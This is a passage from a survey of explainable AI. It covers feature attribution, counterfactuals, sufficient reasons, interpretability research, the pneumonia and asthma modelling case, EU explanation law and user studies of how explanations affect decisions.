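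Features that occur together cause a further difficulty. Suppose a fourth feature, D, always has the same value as C in the data, and the classifier ignores it. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the classifier's average output among cases that share the values in *S*. Knowing that D is true then reveals that C is true, so D gets exactly as much credit as C, which misleads someone who wants to know what the classifier uses. The usual shortcut treats the features as independent and correctly gives D zero, but it has to run the classifier on cases where D is true and C is false. These cases never occur, so there is no reason to trust the classifier's output on them.

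*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard. In practice, the work can grow very rapidly with the number of features, so shortcuts are usually necessary. Lundberg and Lee's approximations sample combinations of features, and can assume that features are independent or that the model is linear. They also developed faster versions for particular kinds of model. More computing reduces the errors from sampling, but not those from a false assumption.

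People still use the method despite these criticisms. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes explaining individual predictions by feature attribution as extremely popular. In 2025, Olivier Létoffé, Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva continued the criticism by examining classifiers for which even exactly computed SHAP scores rank the features misleadingly. They proposed a new definition of the scores to avoid the known cases.

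### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for such explanations in 2017, largely with people affected by automated decisions in mind. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. A program finds this explanation by searching for the input closest to hers that gets a different output. The explanation does not have to reveal or approximate the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on the altered application.

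Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that counterfactuals help because they show how a model behaves in new situations and because people are good at inferring general rules from a few examples. People can also infer the wrong rule. The applicant might reasonably think that any increase above £3,000 would be enough, but a learned model might reject her again at £5,000.

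There are often several equally good counterfactuals. In the three-feature example, a user could learn that making A and C false would change the output, or that making B and C false would. Each is true but leaves out a feature the other includes. For numerical features, which counterfactual is closest also depends on the units, since somebody must decide whether £1,000 of income is a larger change than one year in a job. The suggested change may also be impossible or have side effects. The applicant can't become younger, and if she moves to a better-paid job elsewhere, her time with her current employer goes back to zero.

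The bank may also retrain its model before she reapplies. A 2024 survey by Junqi Jiang and colleagues reviewed methods for finding counterfactuals that remain valid despite retraining or small errors in carrying out the advice. These methods usually have to recommend a larger change than the minimum, so their advice describes the present model less exactly but is more likely to remain useful.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

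Unlike a counterfactual, which shows how to change an output, a sufficient reason shows which conditions guarantee it. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, call this an abductive explanation, a minimal set of conditions that is enough for the model to predict a class. The set is enough if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take, and minimal if no condition can be dropped.

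The simplest way to find a reason is to start with all the features and try to drop each in turn, keeping only those needed to guarantee the answer. For the three-feature classifier, dropping A leaves B and C, which still guarantee "yes". Dropping B then leaves C, which is enough by itself, so the reason is {C}. Dropping C first leads to {A, B} instead. Both reasons are correct, and a user who receives only one might not realise that there is another.

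The two kinds of explanation are closely connected, because changing the output requires breaking every sufficient reason. Making C false breaks {C}, and making either A or B false breaks {A, B}, so the smallest counterfactuals change two features.

Mattioli and colleagues note that such formal methods offer guarantees that the most popular explanation methods often lack. The guarantee does not depend on random samples, a baseline or a definition of "near". The three-feature classifier needs only a few checks, but for a network, a program has to prove that no setting of the dropped features could change the output, which can take far too long if the network is large. To reduce this time, Shahaf Bassan and colleagues proposed in 2025 first building a much smaller network, designed so that any reason sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and then refining the smaller network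 if the reason is too long. Speed is still a serious limit on the approach.

A sufficient reason can also be correct but too long to help, because it must guarantee the classifier's output for any values of the dropped features, including combinations that never occur. For an image classifier, the output must stay the same even when the rest of the picture is filled with arbitrary pixels, so the reason may include much of the picture. One could restrict the guarantee to realistic pictures, but would then have to define "realistic".

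Critics and defenders of Shapley values disagree partly about whether sufficient reasons are the right test of them. When A is true, B is false and C is true, the only minimal sufficient reason is {C}. If missing features are true or false with equal probability, the Shapley values are 1/24 for A, −1/12 for B and 5/12 for C. Critics object that A and B get nonzero scores even though neither is needed once C is known. A defender can reply that the scores measure something else, since learning only that A is true raises the chance of "yes" from 5/8 to 3/4. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but the scores are misleading when read as a list of what the output depended on.

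### Looking inside the network

Methods that use only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish between two classifiers that always agree. For example, "(A and B) or C" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)". One network might have an internal unit for "A and B" and a final unit that fires if that unit or C is active. Another might have units for "A or C" and "B or C" and a final unit that requires both. The single unit that adds A + B + 2C has none of these parts. All three have the same Shapley values, counterfactuals and sufficient reasons for every input, so an engineer who wants to know a network's intermediate steps has to look inside it.

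Researchers usually proceed roughly as follows:

1. They run the network on many inputs and record the activity of its internal units.
2. They look for a unit, or a pattern across many units, that is active for a recognisable kind of input. They call this an internal feature.
3. They trace how some internal features raise or lower the activity of others. A group of connected features that does an identifiable job is a circuit.
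4. They test the proposed circuit by intervening, for example by switching off a feature to see whether the output changes as expected.

The fourth step matters most, because a unit can be active whenever A and B are both true without affecting the output. The test also needs a case where nothing else would produce the same output. In the network with a unit for "A and B", switching that unit off when all three inputs are true doesn't change the output, because C alone is enough for a "yes". If A and B are true but C is false, switching the unit off changes the output from "yes" to "no".

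In large networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes step 2 difficult. A common remedy is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity as a combination of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these patterns are much easier to name than single units. Researchers still choose the names, so McDermott's warning about wishful names applies here as much as it did to GOAL and UNDERSTAND.

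Work from 2025 gives a mixed picture of this approach. Anthropic's researchers found two paths that a model used to add 36 and 59, which shows that people can sometimes recover a method that nobody designed. But when Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, only about 30% of the features in one large autoencoder reappeared. If the features were simply there in the model to find, we would expect far more of them to reappear each time.

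Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder features were useful for detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. Detectors built on these features generalised worse to new kinds of prompt than a simple linear classifier using the raw activity, so the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. The test covered one tool on a practical task, and it leaves open whether other ways of finding internal features would do better.

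Maxime Méloux and colleagues raised a more basic problem, also in 2025. They trained very small networks on simple logical functions so they could search exhaustively for circuits that explained the behaviour. They found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit. The usual tests, including interventions, did not identify a unique explanation. In larger networks, researchers can't search exhaustively and normally stop at the first good circuit they find, so they would not notice the alternatives. However, an engineer may not need a unique explanation, as long as her explanation correctly predicts what her next change will do.

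### Why not use a readable model?

All this effort might be unnecessary if people used models they could read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for this in 2019. She argued that for decisions with serious consequences, such as those in criminal justice and medicine, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box classifiers.

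Her main objection is to surrogates. If a surrogate agreed with the black box in every case, the black box would be unnecessary. If it agrees in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which group a particular case belongs to. The user also has to trust both the surrogate and the black box.

Rudin also disputes that people must give up accuracy to get a readable model. For data in tables, where the columns already mean something, she found little difference in accuracy between complicated and simple models once developers had prepared the data carefully. Her example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial black box that American courts used, could draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. A computer-generated list of three rules, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences,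 was about as accurate. More generally, she argues that if many different models fit a set of data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

The results for TREPAN can support either explaining a network or replacing it with a readable tree. C4.5's readable tree was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network at diagnosing heart disease, which seems like a lot of accuracy to give up for readability. But the tree extracted from the network was only 2.7 points less accurate than the network. A hospital could use that tree to make diagnoses instead of using it to explain the network's, and the tree's disagreements with the network would then no longer matter. The network would be needed only to produce a better tree. However, the data sets are small and the algorithms are old, so the comparison may come out differently with others.

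Lundberg and Lee open their paper with the opposite view, that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets. This is hardest to dispute for images, sound and text, where individual raw inputs mean little. A short list of rules about pixels cannot recognise a face, for example. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples that users can inspect, but a learned network still determines whether two patches are similar. Nobody has a readable alternative to large language models with comparable abilities.

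Her argument about fidelity is also stronger against surrogates than against other explanations, because an explanation can be true without reproducing the whole model. "C alone guarantees this output" is exactly right about the three-feature classifier without describing what happens when C is false. A valid counterfactual is also exactly right about its model. Both can mislead by what they leave out, as MYCIN's answers could, but neither is wrong in a hidden 10% of cases, as a surrogate can be.

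Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a linear model with hundreds of important features, even though each weight can be inspected. Even when a model is small enough to read, the obvious explanation of a prediction can include unnecessary conditions, as Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva showed for decision trees in 2020.

A decision tree for "(A and B) or C" might test A first, then B if A is true, and then C if the answer is still undecided. If A is true, B is false and C is true, the case goes through all three tests before it gets a "yes". The natural explanation is to list all three results along this path, although C alone is enough. Listing "B is false" as a reason is particularly misleading, because the answer would also have been "yes" if B had been true.

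Testing C first would fix this case but cause the same problem in another. When A and B are true and C is false, the path would include "C is false", although A and B are enough. No order works for every input, because whichever feature is tested first is unnecessary for some inputs. In later work, the same three researchers proved that a path can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions. They also found paths with unnecessary conditions throughout trees that standard algorithms had produced, including many that others had published as examples of interpretable models.

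They also gave a fast method for removing the unnecessary conditions from a tree's path, whereas proving which conditions are unnecessary for a large network's decision is often impractical. So despite their result, a readable model keeps a real advantage over a black box, because people can quickly work out exact answers about it. People still have to work those answers out, since the path shows which tests the tree made but not which of them mattered.

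## Who can say whether a learned pattern is right

People can work out exactly what a small, readable model does and still not know whether the patterns in it are right. MYCIN's builders could assume that someone had written each rule for a reason. A learned pattern comes from a training set and an objective, such as predicting which patients will die. Developers choose the training set and the objective but not the pattern, and they may not know it is there.

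This removes a source of answers, though MYCIN's physicians were not always a good one. Anyone with access to the training data can count the cases behind a pattern, whereas a physician who doubted one of MYCIN's certainty factors usually had no cases to count. But the records show only that the pattern held among those patients, given how hospitals treated them. Deciding whether to act on it still requires knowledge from outside the program, as it did with MYCIN's rules.

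The developers can also answer for their choices of whose records to use, what outcome to predict, and what the predictions would be for. In the best-known case of a dangerous learned pattern, nobody chose the pattern, but these choices made it dangerous.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Bruce Buchanan, who had helped to build MYCIN, was one of the project's researchers.

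Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

Another program in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying, which is the opposite of what physicians would expect. The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

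Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 11% of all patients die, and that patients with asthma die 5% of the time in intensive care but would die 20% of the time at home. Hospital records reflect only the 5% rate, so a model trained on them ranks these patients among the safest. If the hospital then sends them home, 20% of them die.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The project used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a developer could fix this by changing one weight.

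Two decades later, Caruana's group returned to one of the data sets with a newer kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and described each patient by 46 features. The model computes

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is a curve learned for feature *j*, and fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of features. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms, and a reader can view each term as a graph. A patient at the baseline risk of about 10% has log-odds of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds, and one point raises the risk to about 23%.

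The new model scored 0.857 on patients it had not seen, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a black-box classifier made of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. It also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, which its asthma graph made obvious. Two other graphs looked suspicious in the same way, because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed these two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone edited the terms.

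The model could not show why asthma lowered the risk. Its features came from the patient's history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray, and none recorded treatment, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could not have mentioned intensive care. A feature attribution would correctly have given asthma a negative number. Testing the model on the held-back patients could not reveal the problem either, because those patients had received the same kind of care. Correcting the asthma term would probably have made the model's test score slightly worse.

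People caught the error because they knew enough about medicine to doubt the rule and enough about hospital practice to explain how it could be true of the records. They also knew that the model was supposed to help decide who would get the treatment that had kept these patients alive, so they could see that the rule was dangerous. Caruana's group could not test the intensive-care explanation with their data and give no figures for it, but it fits both the medical knowledge and the pattern.

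Correcting the model also required outside knowledge. An expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But nearly all the patients with asthma received intensive care, so their records cannot be used to estimate how much higher the risk should be. The expert would have to choose a number, much as MYCIN's experts chose certainty factors.

### Checks from outside the model

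A developer can look for such errors before or during use by documenting the data, validating the model on new populations, asking specialists to review it, and monitoring its results. The pneumonia study shows how much each check can reveal.

Data documentation describes where the records came from, what they leave out and how people coded them. In the heart-rate graph, the predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast hearts but flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana's group found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The data contained a zero for 91% of patients, whose heart rate had been normal or had never been measured. A good description of the data would have warned them about the zeros. It could also have stated that the data left out treatment, which is a reason not to use them to decide who needs treatment. But documentation could not have shown which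 of the model's patterns came from that omission.

Validation on new populations tests whether the patterns a model has learned hold for other patients. For a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013. This is a better test than holding back patients from the same years, but it is still little evidence of how the model would perform at other hospitals. Testing the pneumonia model at a hospital that gave asthma patients only ordinary care could have exposed the asthma rule, because more of them would have died than the model predicted. If every hospital in the test sent them to intensive care, the test would have missed the problem. Validation can show that predictions are accurate under current care, but not what will happen once the predictions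 change that care.

Specialists found the asthma rule during review largely because it was so surprising. The same model learned that cancer raises the risk of death, and Caruana's group readily offered plausible reasons. If good treatment had made a very dangerous condition look only slightly dangerous, its graph would still have shown a higher risk, as expected, and a reviewer would have had little reason to question it.

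The readmission model also had more than 4,000 terms, too many for specialists to examine carefully. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting them by importance, but a term that endangers a small group of patients could be far down the list. Specialists can't always tell whether an odd pattern is real. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumped at around age 86, perhaps because physicians treated very old patients differently or by chance. The researchers proposed training on another sample to see if the jump persisted.

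Monitoring is the only one of these checks that can show the effects of acting on a model's predictions, because it compares them with what happens once people use the model. It could have revealed that asthma patients were dying after being sent home, but only after some had died, and only if someone tracked them as a separate group. The results are also harder to interpret when the model is useful. If it identifies a patient as high-risk and intensive care saves her, the records show that a high-risk patient survived. Retraining the model on those records could teach it that similar patients are low-risk, the same mistake it made with asthma patients.

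### Whether good results are enough

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that a medical system with carefully validated performance does not always need to explain itself. He treated Swartout's demand that a program justify its advice from medical principles as the opposing view. London thought this demand suited engineering, where people understand the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. In medicine, doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

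Explanations have also misled physicians. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. London concluded that a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate system harms patients when it misses their disease.

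London read the asthma case differently from Caruana's group. He argued that the low risk for asthma patients was correct as a forecast of who dies under standard care, and that the mistake was to expect the same forecast to show who would be in danger without treatment. With detailed information about treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous for patients who do not go to intensive care. London therefore wanted developers to specify the task a system is for, as regulators do with drugs, and to test it on that task with varied data. Before routine use, a trial should compare the system with standard care and measure patient outcomes, and audits should continue afterwards.

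This standard is much stricter than a high score on held-back patients. It also answers the complaint that the asthma rule would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because a trial would have measured what happened to patients who were sent home. But a trial could have revealed the problem through patients' deaths, while reading the rule revealed it without harming anyone. London could reply that a careful review of the data might have found the missing treatment information first, but someone would still have had to suspect that it mattered for asthma in particular, and reading the rule gave them a reason to.

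Caruana drew the opposite conclusion from the case. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that was trained on a million patients and scored 0.95 on test data. He said it was not safe to use, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

Like the 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, a trial of a black-box classifier can't show a physician whether the advice suits an unusual patient. Drug trials have this weakness too, but physicians often know enough about a drug to recognise who should not take it. They may not know which facts about a patient should make them hesitate to follow a classifier's advice. A change in hospital practice can also make a model's patterns out of date, although London's audits are meant to catch this.

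Caruana's readable model did better than the black-box classifiers on the pneumonia data in the 2015 comparison, so there was little need to choose between accuracy and readability. When the two do conflict, London's argument is strongest for a narrow task whose results people can check, such as detecting a disease in a scan. It is weaker when the prediction determines the treatment and mistakes are hard to notice. A 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

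### What European law requires people to be told

Courts have had to decide what kind of explanation people can demand. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and the Vienna court that had to enforce this finding asked the EU Court of Justice what the company should do.

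On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

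The ruling therefore requires a company to explain its procedure but not the reasons for it. The court used "principles" to mean how a company turns personal data into a result. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then check whether the lender had the right address history, but she would not learn why moving house should make anyone less likely to pay. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must match how the system worked, so a plausible but inaccurate story about creditworthiness would not satisfy the ruling.

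Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, which on a natural reading include the main reasons for it. The wording does not require anyone to explain why a pattern the system learned is right.

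| | GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Decisions made solely by automated means | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them |
| Procedure | Yes, as applied to the person's data | In part, the role the system played |
| Reasons for the individual decision | Only those that the procedure reveals | Yes, the main elements |
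| Reasons why the pattern is right | No | No |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, notes that the Act treats systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The list also includes emergency triage systems. Article 86 does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since that software falls under a different annex.

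The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems but did not change Article 86. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules include those that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk, so Article 86 covers none. Systems already in use by that date also seem to be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

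Under separate provisions of the postponed EU rules, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must meet quality criteria, and the system's developer must write technical documentation for the authorities. Public bodies that protect rights such as non-discrimination can request access to documents they need for their work. Article 86 gives no such access to a person refused credit, so she may learn that her address counted against her without seeing the evidence that justifies this.

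## What studies of users found

Whether explanations help users depends on what they are supposed to achieve. They might make users more willing to accept the system's advice, better at predicting what it will do, or better at making decisions. These outcomes can conflict. If MYCIN names the wrong organism and its explanation persuades the physician, the physician will be more willing to accept the advice but will make a worse decision. A physician who could always predict MYCIN's answer might still not know whether it was right.

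Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, similarly distinguished between whether people use explanations, what they learn from them, how they see the system afterwards, and how well they decide.

### What physicians asked for

The MYCIN group had relied mostly on intuition when it treated explanation as necessary for a system's acceptance. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty or physicians from the surrounding community. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

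| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

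Explanation came first among the physicians' demands of such programs, and they disagreed about it less than about any other item. Academics and private practitioners wanted much the same things, as did physicians with and without computing experience. After the course, participants demanded more of the programs overall but ranked their demands in the same order, although only half returned the second questionnaire.

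Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate, but their ratings don't establish this. On accuracy, physicians rated only whether a program should *never* be wrong, and a physician who doesn't expect perfection may still care more about accuracy than about explanation. Physicians did not have to choose between an accurate program that explained nothing and a less accurate one that explained its advice. They were also rating the idea of such a program. Nearly half of them had no experience with computers, and the study did not observe anyone taking or refusing a program's advice.

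The sample was also local. Only 41% of the physicians outside the course replied, and those on the course had chosen to attend. Teach and Shortliffe accept in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

The survey is good evidence of what these physicians wanted in 1980, but it measured none of the three outcomes. Later writers have used it to support stronger claims. Lacave and Díez, for instance, cite it for the claim that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they cannot understand how the machine reached it. Teach and Shortliffe themselves recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", which would encourage acceptance whether or not the explanation is faithful or the advice is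 good.

### What changed auditors' minds

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system. The system gave three kinds of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

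The comparison rests on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. In his example, somebody claims that Harry is a British subject. The data are the facts offered in support, here that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general statement that leads from the data to the claim: people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The backing is whatever makes the warrant acceptable, in this case the laws on nationality. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline divides up in the same way:

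- Claim: this patient should not have tetracycline.
- Data: the patient is five.
- Warrant: patients under eight should not have tetracycline.
- Backing: the drug binds to growing teeth and discolours them.

MYCIN could print the data and the warrant. Rereading the warrant would not help a user who doubted it, so it makes sense that a justification, which adds the backing, persuaded the auditors more. An account of strategy fits the scheme less easily. For example, the reason for asking about meningitis before bacteria is not part of the argument that the patient has a particular organism.

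The result supports Clancey and Swartout's view that users missed the reasons behind the rules. But believing the advice more strongly is better only if the advice is right. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where, as in auditing, decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. A persuasive explanation is also most dangerous in those fields, because users have little else to go by. The study also had only twenty participants, which is few for comparing three kinds of explanation.

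### When people ask at all

An explanation facility that waits for the user to type WHY depends on users asking for explanations. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, found conflicting evidence on how often they do. When people advise one another, explanations occur throughout the conversation, but people working with computers seldom asked for any, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. Gilbert suggests that users do not expect useful explanations from a machine, that the oddness of talking to one discourages questions, and that the explanations on offer were not very helpful.

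He also says that users of advisory systems generally have no firm expectation of what the output will be. When they see it, they usually try to explain it themselves, and ask for an explanation only if they can't or if the output conflicts with what they already believe.

*Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviews experiments done mainly with knowledge-based systems. It concludes that explanations matter to users when they notice an anomaly, want to learn, or need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Users go without an explanation if getting it takes too much effort. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend making explanations specific to the case and either showing them automatically, where this is not intrusive, or putting them behind a link. Suitably designed explanations improved both performance and learning in the experiments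 they reviewed. Gregor and Benbasat also expect explanations with adequate backing, in Toulmin's sense, to produce more trust and agreement.

If people ask for explanations only when they are surprised, a system that explains only on request can leave plausible errors unnoticed. A physician using MYCIN would type WHY on seeing an unexpected organism, but probably not on seeing a wrong one that seemed plausible. In either case, asking for an explanation could have exposed a faulty rule.

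### Explanations of learned models and the quality of decisions

In experiments with learned models, users usually see the explanation along with the prediction, without having to ask. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare people who get both with people who get only the prediction. A comparison with people who get no help mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction.

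In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Haag (2026) made both comparisons in a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 27 articles. In all the tasks, people sorted cases into categories, and the outcome was how well they did it.

- Against people with no support, from studies with 4,589 participants, those with predictions and explanations performed better on average.
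- Against people who saw only the predictions, from studies with 7,706 participants, the extra gain was small.

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. Even the small gain from explanations may be overestimated, since studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements. The results also varied widely between experiments. Haag cites one suggestion that explanations help people let go of a first guess, and one study in which explanations changed how people weighed information and led them to make worse decisions.

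Results from medicine look more favourable, though with caveats. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured an effect on clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnosis, but the count gives small studies the same weight as large ones. In one study, examples of similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, neurosurgical diagnoses improved from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the clinicians received AI assistance along with the explanations, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the explanations. Four studies found no significant change, including one in which emergency physicians kept to their original diagnoses.

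Explanations can help in particular tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether reviews were positive or negative. It measures an explanation's value as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. In the deception task, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy. The reanalysis also estimates that ideal use of the explanations could have improved on the prediction alone by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other. People missed much of this improvement because they did not apply all the helpful information in the explanations.

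One possible reason is that participants rarely had a chance to learn how. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had combined in 2024. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included such feedback.

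Berger's group measured synergy, meaning how far people working with an AI outperformed the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The figures are in standard deviations, and a negative figure means the combination did worse than the better of the two.

| Conditions | Number of results | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
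| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Synergy can be negative, as with the figure of −0.31, without explanations having made people worse at the task. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, the AI 90%, and the two together 85%. The person has gained 15 percentage points from the help, but synergy is negative because the AI would have done better alone. Haag can therefore report an improvement over unaided people while Berger's group reports a loss.

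The difference between the last two rows is more interesting. People who learn after each case whether the AI was right can discover which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Without feedback, a convincing explanation looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is still thin. The last row rests on 24 results, its interval includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. They also note that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning, which matters in medicine, where a physician may wait days to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

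### Noticing wrong advice

If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise their average accuracy, even if they get no better at catching its mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Participants received either one combined recommendation or separate advice for each type of data, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and 3.8 points with the separate advice. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the data are compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

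In other experiments, explanations made over-reliance worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier work in which people who read long explanations supporting the AI's answer tended to believe them if they sounded plausible, without checking whether they were accurate or consistent. As a remedy, the paper tests showing such explanations only when a user's trust is low, in the hope that a doubtful user will read them more critically.

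*Imperfections of XAI* (2025) reports an experiment with 136 participants in which incorrect explanations changed how much people relied on the AI and how well people and AI performed together. An explanation can therefore affect a decision even when it is wrong about the case or the model.

People might do better by looking at the evidence instead of the system's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use the AI's advice, its explanations, and the underlying evidence. Those who said they relied on the system more also followed its advice more often (a correlation of .425) and used its explanations slightly more (.26), but they tended to use the evidence less. These are only associations, so reading explanations may build trust, or people who already trust a system may be content with its explanation while doubters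 check the evidence.

### Predicting what the system will do

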